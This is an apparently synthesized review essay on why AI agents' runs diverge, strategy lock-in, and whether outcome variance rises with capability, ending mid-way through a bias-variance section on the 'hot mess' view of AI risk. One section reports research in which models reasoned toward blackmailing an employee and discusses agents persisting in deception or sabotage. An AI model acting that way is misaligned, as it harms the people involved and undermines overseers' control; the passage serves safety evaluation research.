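# Whether AI agents vary more from run to run as they grow more capable, and how safety tests should respond

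## How small early differences become different strategies

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes some text, calls a tool (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file), reads the result and writes again, for dozens or even thousands of rounds. A run is one complete attempt at a task. Two runs of the same agent on the same task start with identical input text, but they usually soon diverge.

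At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, which is the text the model conditions on from then on. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow program and could investigate either the database or the cache, and the random choice leads it to the database. Its next command lists database queries, and the output, which may run to several pages, joins the context. A few steps later the agent edits a query file. The edit stays on disk and affects every later test result, even after the early conversation has dropped out of the context. The agent could still investigate the cache, but this is now less likely because nearly all of its context concerns the database.

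A run is path-dependent when early events change the probabilities of later ones. Strategy lock-in is a stronger condition in which the agent settles on one approach early and keeps it, even when another would work better.

### The urn

The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how much the first few chance events can affect later ones. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After two reds, it is 3/4.

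In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a different value in each urn, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The standard deviation of the final share is 29 percentage points. Without the extra ball that reinforces each draw, luck would average out, and the share of red among 1,000 draws would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points around one half.

If r of the first n draws are red, the long-run share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1, and its mean is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After a single red draw, the expected long-run share is 2/3, and red has a 3/4 chance of ending in the majority. After three reds in a row, the expected share is 4/5 and the chance of a majority is 15/16. Later draws matter less. The first draw changes the expected share by about 17 percentage points, and the hundredth changes it by less than one. Averaged over all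 possible openings, the first n draws account for n/(n + 2) of the variance in the long-run share, which is a third after one draw, half after two and five sixths after ten. All the draws after the tenth together account for the remaining sixth.

This urn never locks in, since both colours keep turning up, and lock-in requires steeper reinforcement. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count, one red draw makes the next red 80% likely and two make it 90% likely. In 54% of such urns the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn, and in the rest one colour eventually takes over completely. So whether an early accident only makes a strategy more likely or locks the run into it depends on how steeply an agent's preference rises with what it has already done, which experiments have to measure. Unlike the urn, agents also get evidence about whether an approach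 is working, which can lead them to abandon it.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) set up a situation close to the urn. An agent had to give each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helper models. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent saw both records before each choice. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did 30 runs. Within a run, they tended to choose the same helper nearly every time, and in many runs it was the worse one. The runs split between the helpers in the same way when both were equally good, which is how the steep urn behaves.

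In a further test with helpers at 60% and 40%, the Qwen agent finished with the worse helper in half of its runs. When Choi and colleagues added the formula for a textbook exploration rule, which gives a bonus to the less-tried option, to the prompt, the figure fell to 23%. It fell to zero when a calculator supplied the rule's scores, so the lock-in came from how the agent used its evidence. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, and all three are now old, so the effect may differ in size in current agents.

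### How soon coding runs separate

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how runs separate in ordinary programming work. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check the solutions. They ran it ten times for each of twelve set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. The set-ups combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds (the program that feeds the model its context and executes its tool calls) and two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle repeated runs of the same task should be identical.

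For all three models, the median first difference between two runs fell within the first one per cent of the run. It came at the fifth token with DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, and at the ninth with Qwen3-32B. Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed it to tokens 56 and 32, because floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests still decide near-ties between tokens.

In one pair of temperature-0 runs, for example, the agent had to make a class in the Django web framework iterable. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one proposed to search for the class and the other to check the source code. The first searched a single file and the second a whole directory. The first run pasted the new method into the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed, while the second found the right place and passed.

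This is only one pair of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues did not restart the agent many times from each of the two wordings at token 94, so both wordings may have had the same odds of success, and the bad paste may have been an unrelated mistake. The early position of the first difference proves little by itself, because any two long texts sampled from a model will differ somewhere near the start, whether or not the difference matters.

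Each set-up ran the whole benchmark ten times, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across set-ups. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the gap. Devstral-2 on the simpler scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.1 points at its recommended temperature and 1.6 points at zero, where its scores ranged from 60.6% to 66.6%.

Those numbers understate how much results on a single task vary, because luck largely cancels out over 500 tasks. Even if every task had an independent 35% chance of success, the total score would have a standard deviation of only about 2.1 points. All twelve set-ups showed less than that, but their results on individual tasks could still be very unpredictable.

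Two other measures are based on task success: pass@5, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds, and pass^5, the probability that all five do. At temperature 0 on the R2E-Gym scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks in an average single run. Its pass@5 was 60.3% and its pass^5 was 11.6%. The paper's headline gap of 24.9 points is between the single-run average and pass@5, although its introduction describes it as a gap between best and worst cases. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is 48.7 points, which means that on nearly half the tasks, five runs would include both successes and failures. On the simpler scaffold, the same model at the same temperature had a difference of 28.4 points. The spread, or how far results differ between runs of one agent on the same task, therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so a comparison between models has to hold the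 scaffold fixed.

Run-to-run variation in the total score affects how many repeats are needed to compare two agents. If the standard deviation is σ and the true difference is Δ, each agent must run the full benchmark about 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)² times for a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated this number for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed.

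| True improvement | Repeats if σ = 0.7 points | Repeats if σ = 1.5 points | Repeats if σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other measurements also show runs separating early, but suggest that this separation is less decisive. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first differences in tool calls fell within the first two steps, and task ambiguity caused more inconsistency than the choice of model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models each attempted 100 tasks ten times. Their actions also diverged early, but agreement between runs at the second step barely predicted whether the majority answer would be correct. The prediction scored 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

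### Drift away from the usual path

Since the opening steps predict so little, the damage may build up later. Lee (2026) argues for this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 realistic office and engineering tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. The study's main strength is that it compares successful and failed runs within each pair, which holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed.

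Lee defined a task's canonical path as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Each run was scored on its overlap with that set, calculated as the number of tools in both divided by the number in either. Across the 488 pairings with enough data, successful runs scored an average of 0.060 higher than failed ones, and they scored higher on 56 of 70 tasks. Lee estimates that a gap of this size corresponds to a success rate about five percentage points higher. The gap was indistinguishable from zero through the first half of the run and became clear only towards the end. A call to a tool outside the canonical set raised the chance that the next call would also fall outside it by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

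The association between leaving the path and failing is solid. It holds after controlling for run length and for tools that the task's subject makes obvious, and after removing the most influential task. But it does not establish Lee's claim that leaving the path causes failure. Each run's seed was assigned at random, but whether the agent stays on the path depends on what happens during the run. For example, a page that fails to load could lead the agent to try unusual tools as a workaround and also cause it to fail.

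Failure can also cause the deviation. In Lee's example, the canonical tools are one that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that declares the job done. A run that gets stuck before the writing stage will not use the later tools because it is failing, so its deviation will show up late, where the gap appears. Retries can also inflate the 22.7-point figure, because retrying an unusual tool counts as one deviation leading to another. Agents on this benchmark retried the same failed tool in about 47% of errors.

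Lee concedes that some unobserved feature of a run could raise both adherence and success. Lee also did not restart any runs, so the predicted gain of 8.8 points from restarting those that strayed comes only from a statistical model. The flat first half does not rule out an early mistake, because tool names are a coarse record of what an agent does. An agent that misreads a file at the start may call the same tools as one that reads it correctly for a long time afterward.

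Experiments that change a model's history give stronger evidence that the history can cause it to go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model that sees its own past errors in the context makes more errors. The paper found that Gemma 3 12B kept working correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. This remedy suits only tasks whose later steps don't need information from old turns.

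### Idea basins

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) looked for lock-in on open-ended problems with many workable approaches and a continuous score, where it should be easiest to see. Their agents repeatedly proposed a solution, had it scored and revised it, for hours or days. Eight runs on one programming-contest problem, with the same model and starting point, reached best scores between 68.3 and 100.0. Each run went through long periods without improvement, and the gaps between runs remained after considerable further computation.

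To see whether the runs were pursuing different ideas, Cai and colleagues took up to 51 submissions from each run and had a language model describe what each one did, leaving out coding style. The model then compared the descriptions in threes and judged which were most alike in approach. An algorithm used about 6,000 of these judgments per task to place the submissions on a two-dimensional map. Each run's submissions mostly clustered together and stayed in the same region, which the researchers call an idea basin. The maps agreed with 85% of the judgments that the algorithm had not used, compared with 50% expected by chance and 56% from knowing only which run each submission came from. Maps made with a second method agreed with 83%.

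This shows that the maps capture the judging model's sense of similarity. It is weaker evidence that the basins have real edges, since the shaded regions come from a clustering algorithm that will divide any cloud of points into groups, and a single model wrote all the descriptions and made all the comparisons. The differences between tasks are more persuasive. On another contest problem the two best runs shared one region and all the others sat in a second. On job-shop scheduling, where scores varied little, the regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them, and Cai and colleagues claim no basins there. (In a side experiment on logic formulas they also found the spread widest at middling difficulty.)

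Their intervention, fork-and-flush, tests what keeps a run on the same strategy. Four agents start from scratch, and the best one continues. At one third and two thirds of the budget, four new branches each receive a copy of the current files and an empty conversation. Each branch works for about 6% of the budget, and the one with the best score continues. On 13 tasks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and equal computing budgets, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for uninterrupted single runs and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs. The exception was a code-breaking task, where single runs solved an average of 155 of 200 instances and fork-and-flush solved 145.

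Part of that gain would appear even if no run ever locked in, because keeping the best of four noisy continuations raises scores anyway. Cai and colleagues therefore tried the ingredients separately on 11 of the tasks:

| Method | Average rescaled score, 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Clear the conversation, no branching | 0.55 |
| Branch, keep the conversation | 0.57 |
| Branch and clear the conversation | 0.71 |

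Of the method's ingredients, clearing the conversation bears most directly on lock-in, but its effect varied by task in ways the average doesn't show. Used alone, it raised the mean score on six tasks and lowered it on five. On one contest problem it scored 160.8, far above the full method's 129.7, but on the problem with the eight runs it scored 79.7, compared with 84.3 when the agent was left alone. With about five runs per task, some of this variation is surely noise.

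An agent's files also keep it close to its starting point. In one run on packing irregular tiles, four branches started with the same files and no conversation history. Three stayed within one typical step of where they started, while the fourth moved 43 typical steps in its first submission and won. In each round, two of the four branches were told to pick a different approach, and those branches won 46% of the time, no better than chance.

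### Slow runs and locked runs

A run that scores poorly at the end of its budget may be locked into a bad approach, or it may be approaching the same result as the other runs more slowly. A plateau in the score is evidence of lock-in but not proof, since a slow run can also stall for a long time before its next improvement.

Testers can tell these two cases apart by copying the agent's full state, including files and conversation, partway through each run and continuing from that copy many times. If the runs differ only in speed, continuations from different runs end up with the same mix of strategies once they have enough time. If the runs are locked, each set of continuations keeps its parent run's strategy, even with extra time.

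The share of the variance in outcomes already settled by a given step measures how early this happens. It equals the variance between the average outcomes of different midpoints at that step, divided by the total variance in outcomes. For the urn, the share is n/(n + 2) after n draws. If each step of a run contributed equally and independently to the result, a tenth of the variance would be settled a tenth of the way through. A share far above that proportion early in the run indicates path dependence. The run counts as locked in on a worse approach only if continuing it would also do worse than a fresh start with the remaining budget.

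Shen, Tang and colleagues ran much of this test on coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 tasks eight times each. On 105 tasks, all eight runs had the same outcome. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, so accidents within a run had much chance to change the outcome on only a minority of tasks. The researchers took 47 failed runs from those 21 tasks, rebuilt their intermediate states and restarted the agent from them, an average of 331 times per failed run.

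The chance of success always reaches zero by the end of a failed run, but it can fall suddenly or gradually. Shen and colleagues call the fall a cliff if a single drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. They found both, but erosion was more common. In their calculations, restarting from scratch once a new run had a clearly better chance than the current one raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. This is good evidence that some runs get trapped, though only for one mid-sized model on tasks at the edge of its ability.

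Reading a transcript does not reliably show which step caused a run to fail. Four AI judges marked the first mistake in each failed run, but at 64 of the 95 distinct steps they marked, the measured chance of success had not dropped. This casts doubt on timings based on reading alone. Annotators in *Failure as a Process* (2026) reviewed 1,184 failed coding runs and placed the median decisive error at step 7, the point of no return around step 12 and the first visible sign around step 16. Without reruns, we cannot tell how many of those errors were decisive.

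*Forking Fast* (2026) reports that resampling a model's text from every position, with enough repeats, gives odds that stay steady almost everywhere and jump at a few forking points, as *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had hypothesised. With few repeats, sampling noise produces jumps that look the same. Shen and colleagues had 32 or more restarts on both sides of the steepest drop in only 13 of their 47 runs, so the exact position of many of those drops remains uncertain.

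The largest dataset is evidence against early lock-in being common. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs and trained several kinds of monitor to predict success from the opening of a run. Among runs of the same task, a monitor that had seen the first 20,000 tokens did no better than chance at telling successful runs from failures. By that point, 88% of runs in the main dataset had executed tests and a third had edited code.

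A run's outcome may already be settled even when a monitor cannot predict it. The restart results are stronger evidence that runs are not often trapped that early. Letting a run continue beat abandoning it for a fresh one, at lower cost, in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold. If early trapping were common, fresh starts should have won more often. However, fresh starts discarded all the files and had only the remaining budget, whereas the branches of Cai and colleagues kept their files. The two results are compatible if much of what a run accumulates is worth keeping and only some of it traps the run.

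Similar behaviour across runs doesn't prove commitment either. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared the internal states of a question-answering agent across ten runs per question. When the states were similar by the fourth step, the runs varied less in length. But runs that had retrieved similar documents also behaved alike, and this shared evidence explained much of the link between similar states and consistent behaviour. Confidently wrong agents looked about as settled as correct ones.

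### From task scores to harmful strategies

All of these experiments measure whether an agent succeeds at a task or how it goes about it, so it is an inference that an agent that turns to deception or sabotage early in a run would stick with it in the same way. The mechanism gives some reason to expect this, because an agent whose context is full of one plan is more likely to continue with that plan, whatever it is. But safety training may act again at every step and pull the agent back, as a failing test does in coding. A score that rewards refinement may also encourage agents to persist in a way they would not with harmful behavior.

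The closest to direct evidence comes from *Thought Branches* (2025), which resampled the written reasoning of four models in a scenario where the model can blackmail an employee. Sentences that formed a plan had an unusually strong influence on whether the model went through with the blackmail, while sentences about the model's own survival had almost none. This places the point of commitment within the reasoning before a single decision, but doesn't show whether an agent would keep to such a plan through hours of work. Restarting agents from just before and just after these planning sentences would test that. It is also a way to search for harmful strategies that ordinary runs seldom reach.

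## Why spread may rise or fall as a model improves

A better model may vary either more or less from run to run than its predecessor, largely because the variance depends on how often the model succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and largest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. An upgrade that raises p from 10% to 50% therefore increases the variance from 0.09 to 0.25, and a further upgrade to 90% brings it back to 0.09.

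The relative spread of successes, their standard deviation divided by their mean, falls as a model improves. It equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate, so it drops from 3 at 10% success to 1/3 at 90%. But safety testers usually count failures, and the relative spread of failures is √(p/(1 − p)), which rises from 1/3 to 3 over the same range. Two testers could therefore report opposite trends for the same models if one counts successes and the other counts failures.

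A benchmark's average score does not determine the run-to-run variance either. A model that averages 50% might succeed half the time on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these cases with the law of total variance. For an average score p, the total variance, p(1 − p), equals the variance in success rates between tasks plus the average run-to-run variance within tasks. All of the variance is run-to-run in the first case and between tasks in the second.

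*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports what looks like direct evidence that spread grows with capability. Ten open-weight models made three attempts at each of 396 tasks, which would take a human from a few minutes to over two hours. For each model, the researchers divided the variance in success on the longer tasks by the variance on the shorter ones. This ratio was at least 2.37 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the other six, so the researchers call a high ratio a sign of capability.

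Most of this pattern follows from the success rates. The last column below gives p(1 − p), calculated from those rates alone.

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Published ratio | Ratio from p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
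| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Longer tasks lowered the strong models' success rates towards 50%, where variance is highest, and the weak models' rates towards zero. The published variance is also calculated across tasks, so it mixes differences in difficulty with differences between runs. Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models that combine a high ratio with high success on long tasks, but a model that solved every long task would have a ratio of zero.

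### The MAX-3-SAT experiment

Cai and colleagues tested the link between difficulty and spread on MAX-3-SAT, a puzzle whose difficulty they could adjust. A formula consists of many clauses, each involving three true-or-false variables. A clause holds if at least one of its variables has the required value, and the aim is to choose values that make as many clauses hold as possible. More variables make the puzzle harder, and fresh random formulas rule out memorised answers.

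Three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, worked on formulas of 10 to 100,000 variables. Each combination of model and size had 8 to 32 runs. The score was the share of the gap between random guessing and WalkSAT, a strong classical solver, that a run closed:

score = (failed clauses when guessing − failed clauses in the run) / (failed clauses when guessing − failed clauses with WalkSAT)

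The spread was close to zero when a model matched WalkSAT or did no better than guessing, and it was widest at scores in between. A quadratic curve fitted to all the points peaked at an average score of 0.497.

Some of this shape was unavoidable. When a score lies between 0 and 1 and averages a, its variance cannot exceed a(1 − a), so the spread must shrink as the average nears 0 or 1. A quadratic curve is also symmetric, so it will peak near the middle when fitted to points that are low at both ends. The exact location of the peak is therefore weak evidence.

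All three models fell on the same curve. At a given average score, the largest model varied about as much as the smallest, although it was working on larger formulas. If capability itself increased the spread, the largest model should have varied more than the others at the same average score.

Cai and colleagues also take the spread as a sign that runs explored separate idea basins. But they did not map the solutions in this experiment, and the same curve could appear if all the runs followed one strategy and some were luckier than others.

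### Longer tasks

The same upgrade can lower variance on shorter tasks and raise it on longer ones. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time. The agent then has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, which is where variance peaks, at 0.25. If an upgrade raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the agent has about a 50% chance at 693 steps instead. The upgrade cuts the variance on the 69-step task from 0.25 to 0.06, but raises it on the 693-step task from almost nothing to 0.25.

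*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured success at several task lengths, with three runs per setting. It gives figures for the spread between runs in one domain, in which a model plans the movements of two simulated robot arms. The published figures are consistent with nine tasks per run. The table compares each standard deviation with the one chance alone would produce if all nine tasks had the same odds of success.

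| Task length | GPT-5-mini: success ± SD | SD from chance | Claude-4-Sonnet: success ± SD | SD from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.926 ± 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.963 ± 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Second | 0.407 ± 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.259 ± 0.064 | 0.146 |
| Third | 0.259 ± 0.231 | 0.146 | 0.111 ± 0.111 | 0.105 |
| Longest | 0.074 ± 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.037 ± 0.064 | 0.063 |

Both models varied most at the third length, where they succeeded 26% and 11% of the time, rather than near 50%. But three runs are too few to show where variation peaks. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval around a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The largest standard deviation in the table, 0.231, is consistent with three runs that solved zero, three and four of the nine tasks.

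By contrast, relative spread for Claude-4-Sonnet rose at every length, from 0.07 to 1.7, mainly because the average fell. These results fit the arithmetic of success and failure, but there are too few of them to test anything beyond it.

### What could widen the spread

As models improve, people give them harder and longer tasks. Cai and colleagues expect spread to persist because they think research will always take place at the edge of what models can do. Their experiment did not test this forecast about how people will use models. If difficulty rises exactly in step with ability, the success rate stays the same, and so does the variance of a yes-or-no result. Harder tasks can therefore keep spread from disappearing, but spread will grow only if something else changes, such as the size of the possible gains and losses.

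A stronger model may also carry out more strategies. A weak agent running a shop might only cut prices, while a strong one could also negotiate with suppliers or open a second shop. This widens the spread if runs use different strategies and those strategies earn different amounts on average. By the law of total variance, the variance in earnings is the variance between the strategies' average earnings plus the average variance within each strategy. The first term is zero if all the strategies earn the same on average, however many there are.

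Khanal and colleagues offer some evidence that stronger models vary more in their behaviour. They report "meltdowns", or episodes of disorganised tool use, in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with at most 4% for the other models. They attribute this to more ambitious strategies. However, their detector measures the mix of tools in a window of five calls, and reaching its threshold of 1.711 bits of entropy takes at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, writes code and runs it would trigger the detector, while one stuck repeating a single call would not. The two strong models therefore switched tools more often, which could reflect ambitious strategies or ordinary competent work.

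Third, spread can grow through compounding. Suppose an agent runs a shop that starts with $10,000 and reinvests everything it earns. In half of the runs, the agent settles on a strategy that grows the business by 2% a week, and in the other half, on one that grows it by 3%. The two kinds of shop are worth $12,190 and $13,439 after ten weeks, and $28,003 and $46,509 after a year.

The gap widens this much because each run keeps the same growth rate. If the rate were set at random to 2% or 3% each week, good and bad weeks would largely cancel out.

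| Weeks | Relative spread if each run keeps its rate | Relative spread if the rate changes weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 52 | 25% | 3.5% |
| 104 | 47% | 5.0% |

Strategy lock-in and compounding thus reinforce each other. What a more capable model would do to the spread depends on which runs it improves:

| Weekly growth in the two halves | Standard deviation after a year | Relative spread |
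|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% (original model) | $9,253 | 25% |
| 3% and 4% (one point added to both) | $15,179 | 25% |
| 4% and 6% (both doubled) | $65,051 | 46% |
| 3% and 3% (every run finds the better strategy) | $0 | 0% |

All three upgrades make the agent better at business. One widens the spread by both measures, one widens it only in dollars, and one removes it. In a real market, growth would also slow as the shop ran out of new customers, so the slower runs might catch up.

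### What could narrow it

When an agent corrects its mistakes, earlier deviations shrink instead of compounding. Suppose each step pushes a run off course by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. If the agent removes a tenth of the accumulated deviation at every step, the standard deviation between runs levels off at 2.3 units. After 100 steps, the standard deviation reaches 10 units if the agent removes nothing, and 36 if existing deviations grow by 2% a step.

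Stronger models probably notice more of their own mistakes, which would reduce their spread on a given task. Researchers could test this by planting the same mistake in runs by weak and strong models and measuring how much of its effect remains later. Khanal and colleagues found that success fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and they infer that errors persist. Qwen3 30B, for example, solved 22% of long tasks rather than the predicted 33%. But long tasks may simply contain harder steps. And where a single error is enough to fail a task, errors that cluster in the same runs would make success fall more slowly, because more of the other runs would have no errors.

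Runs may also converge because a better model finds the best strategy every time. Some evidence for this comes from mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four models with a reference set of solutions that many people had posted on the site Art of Problem Solving. The models usually reached the right answer but found fewer distinct valid strategies than the reference set contained, especially in geometry and number theory. Repeated runs on 20 of the problems found more strategies, with diminishing returns, but did not close the gap. Because the reference set pools the work of many people, the comparison does not show that a typical person's solutions vary more than a model's. The study also did not follow one line of models as it improved.

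If the best strategy is a gamble, such as a large bet on one product, outcomes will differ widely even when every run chooses it.

#### Narrowing by post-training

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is the best-documented cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss through the training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

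The comparison covers three training routes, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think and Instruct first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally practised with rewards (reinforcement learning). RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The figures give each version's diversity as a percentage of the raw model's.

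| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The training data seem to matter as much as the method. Think learned from the outputs of only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on broader data, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, but it is poor evidence that a model can improve without losing diversity, because its variants scored close to the raw model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They got 49% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the raw model and 93% for Think.

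Some diversity is lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers, and how much of the loss this explains depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained.

The range of actions an agent takes can narrow in the same way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions that required two linked searches. They ran each version 64 times per question and counted the distinct sequences of search queries. The average was 40.1 for the original model, 14.7 after fine-tuning on 200 expert demonstrations, and 45.5 after reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems.

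Rewording a query counts as a new sequence here, so these numbers overstate the variety of strategies. The effect on results was also small. The version trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 33.5% of single runs, slightly fewer than the original's 36.3%, but solved 81 of 100 questions at least once in 64 runs, compared with 77. It solved five questions that the original never did and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the experiment shows that training on the same problems can narrow or preserve the range of an agent's behaviour, depending on the method.

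#### The "hivemind" dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests, whether the answers come from one model or from different ones. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses reportedly fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. In a set of responses from the original study, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. The responses were therefore highly concentrated, but around one image, the river.

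Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. The original paper treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original paper's same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remains. No one collected human answers for comparison.

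The re-analysis also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. This conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone. They tested only one such change, suppressing the model's written reasoning, which is not enough to support so broad a conclusion.

None of these studies establishes that agents' results converge as models improve. Two agents may describe their plans in nearly the same words and still get very different results because one mistyped a file name. Measures that compare text can miss such a divergence, and can also pick up differences that don't affect the outcome.

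### Predictions that separate the two claims

Whether spread grows with capability or peaks at the edge of a model's ability, it should rise when a weak model starts to make progress on a hard task. But as successive models raise their average score on a fixed task from 50% to 90%, spread should keep growing if it grows with capability and shrink if it peaks at the edge of ability. The claim that spread grows with capability must eventually fail on any score with a ceiling, because a model that always gets full marks has no spread.

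A sharper test would give the stronger model harder versions of a task until its average score matched the weaker model's, then compare their spreads. The spreads should be equal if they depend only on how close the task is to the limit of a model's ability, but the stronger model should vary more if capability itself adds spread. The task needs graded scores, because two models with equal success rates on a single yes-or-no task must have equal variances. The MAX-3-SAT experiment comes closest to this design, and its results suggest a peak in spread, though it covered only three fairly small models and one kind of puzzle.

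Profits and other results without a ceiling need a different test, because there is no top score to help locate the edge of a model's ability. The claim that spread grows must also specify how spread is measured. In the shop example, adding a point to both growth rates widened the spread in dollars but left the relative spread unchanged. Repeated runs can also show why spread grows. If the cause is a wider choice of strategies, differences between strategies should account for a larger share of the variance in stronger models. If the cause is compounding, runs should move further apart the longer they last, and resetting their balances to the same amount partway through should remove most of the gap. Neither claim is directly about error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs, which can rise even while the total spread falls.

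## What the study of inconsistent errors found

An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal will fail the same way on every run, while one that fails through inconsistency may well succeed on a second run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure dominates as models improve and their tasks get longer.

### The survey behind the name

The idea comes from an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans are the cleverest animals, yet they are inconsistent and often work against themselves. Sohl-Dickstein therefore doubted a common argument about AI risk, which assumes that a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal so relentlessly that even a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous.

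To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Those six were told to judge how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal, how consistent its goals are and how far it avoids undermining itself. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

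The survey collected the opinions of only a few people, who agreed far less about coherence than about intelligence. Its instructions also treated several qualities as one. For example, a large company that pursues many aims fits a single goal poorly, even if its departments never obstruct one another. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged that clever entities may only look incoherent because their plans are harder to follow. A footnote stated the hypothesis in measurable terms: when a superintelligent AI does something unwanted, the cause will be mostly variance rather than bias.

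### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues turned that footnote into a measurement. Suppose the right answer to a question is y, and an agent's answers f vary from run to run around an average of m. Each run misses the right answer by y − f, which equals (y − m) + (m − f). Squaring this and averaging over runs gives

average of (y − f)² = (y − m)² + average of (m − f)²

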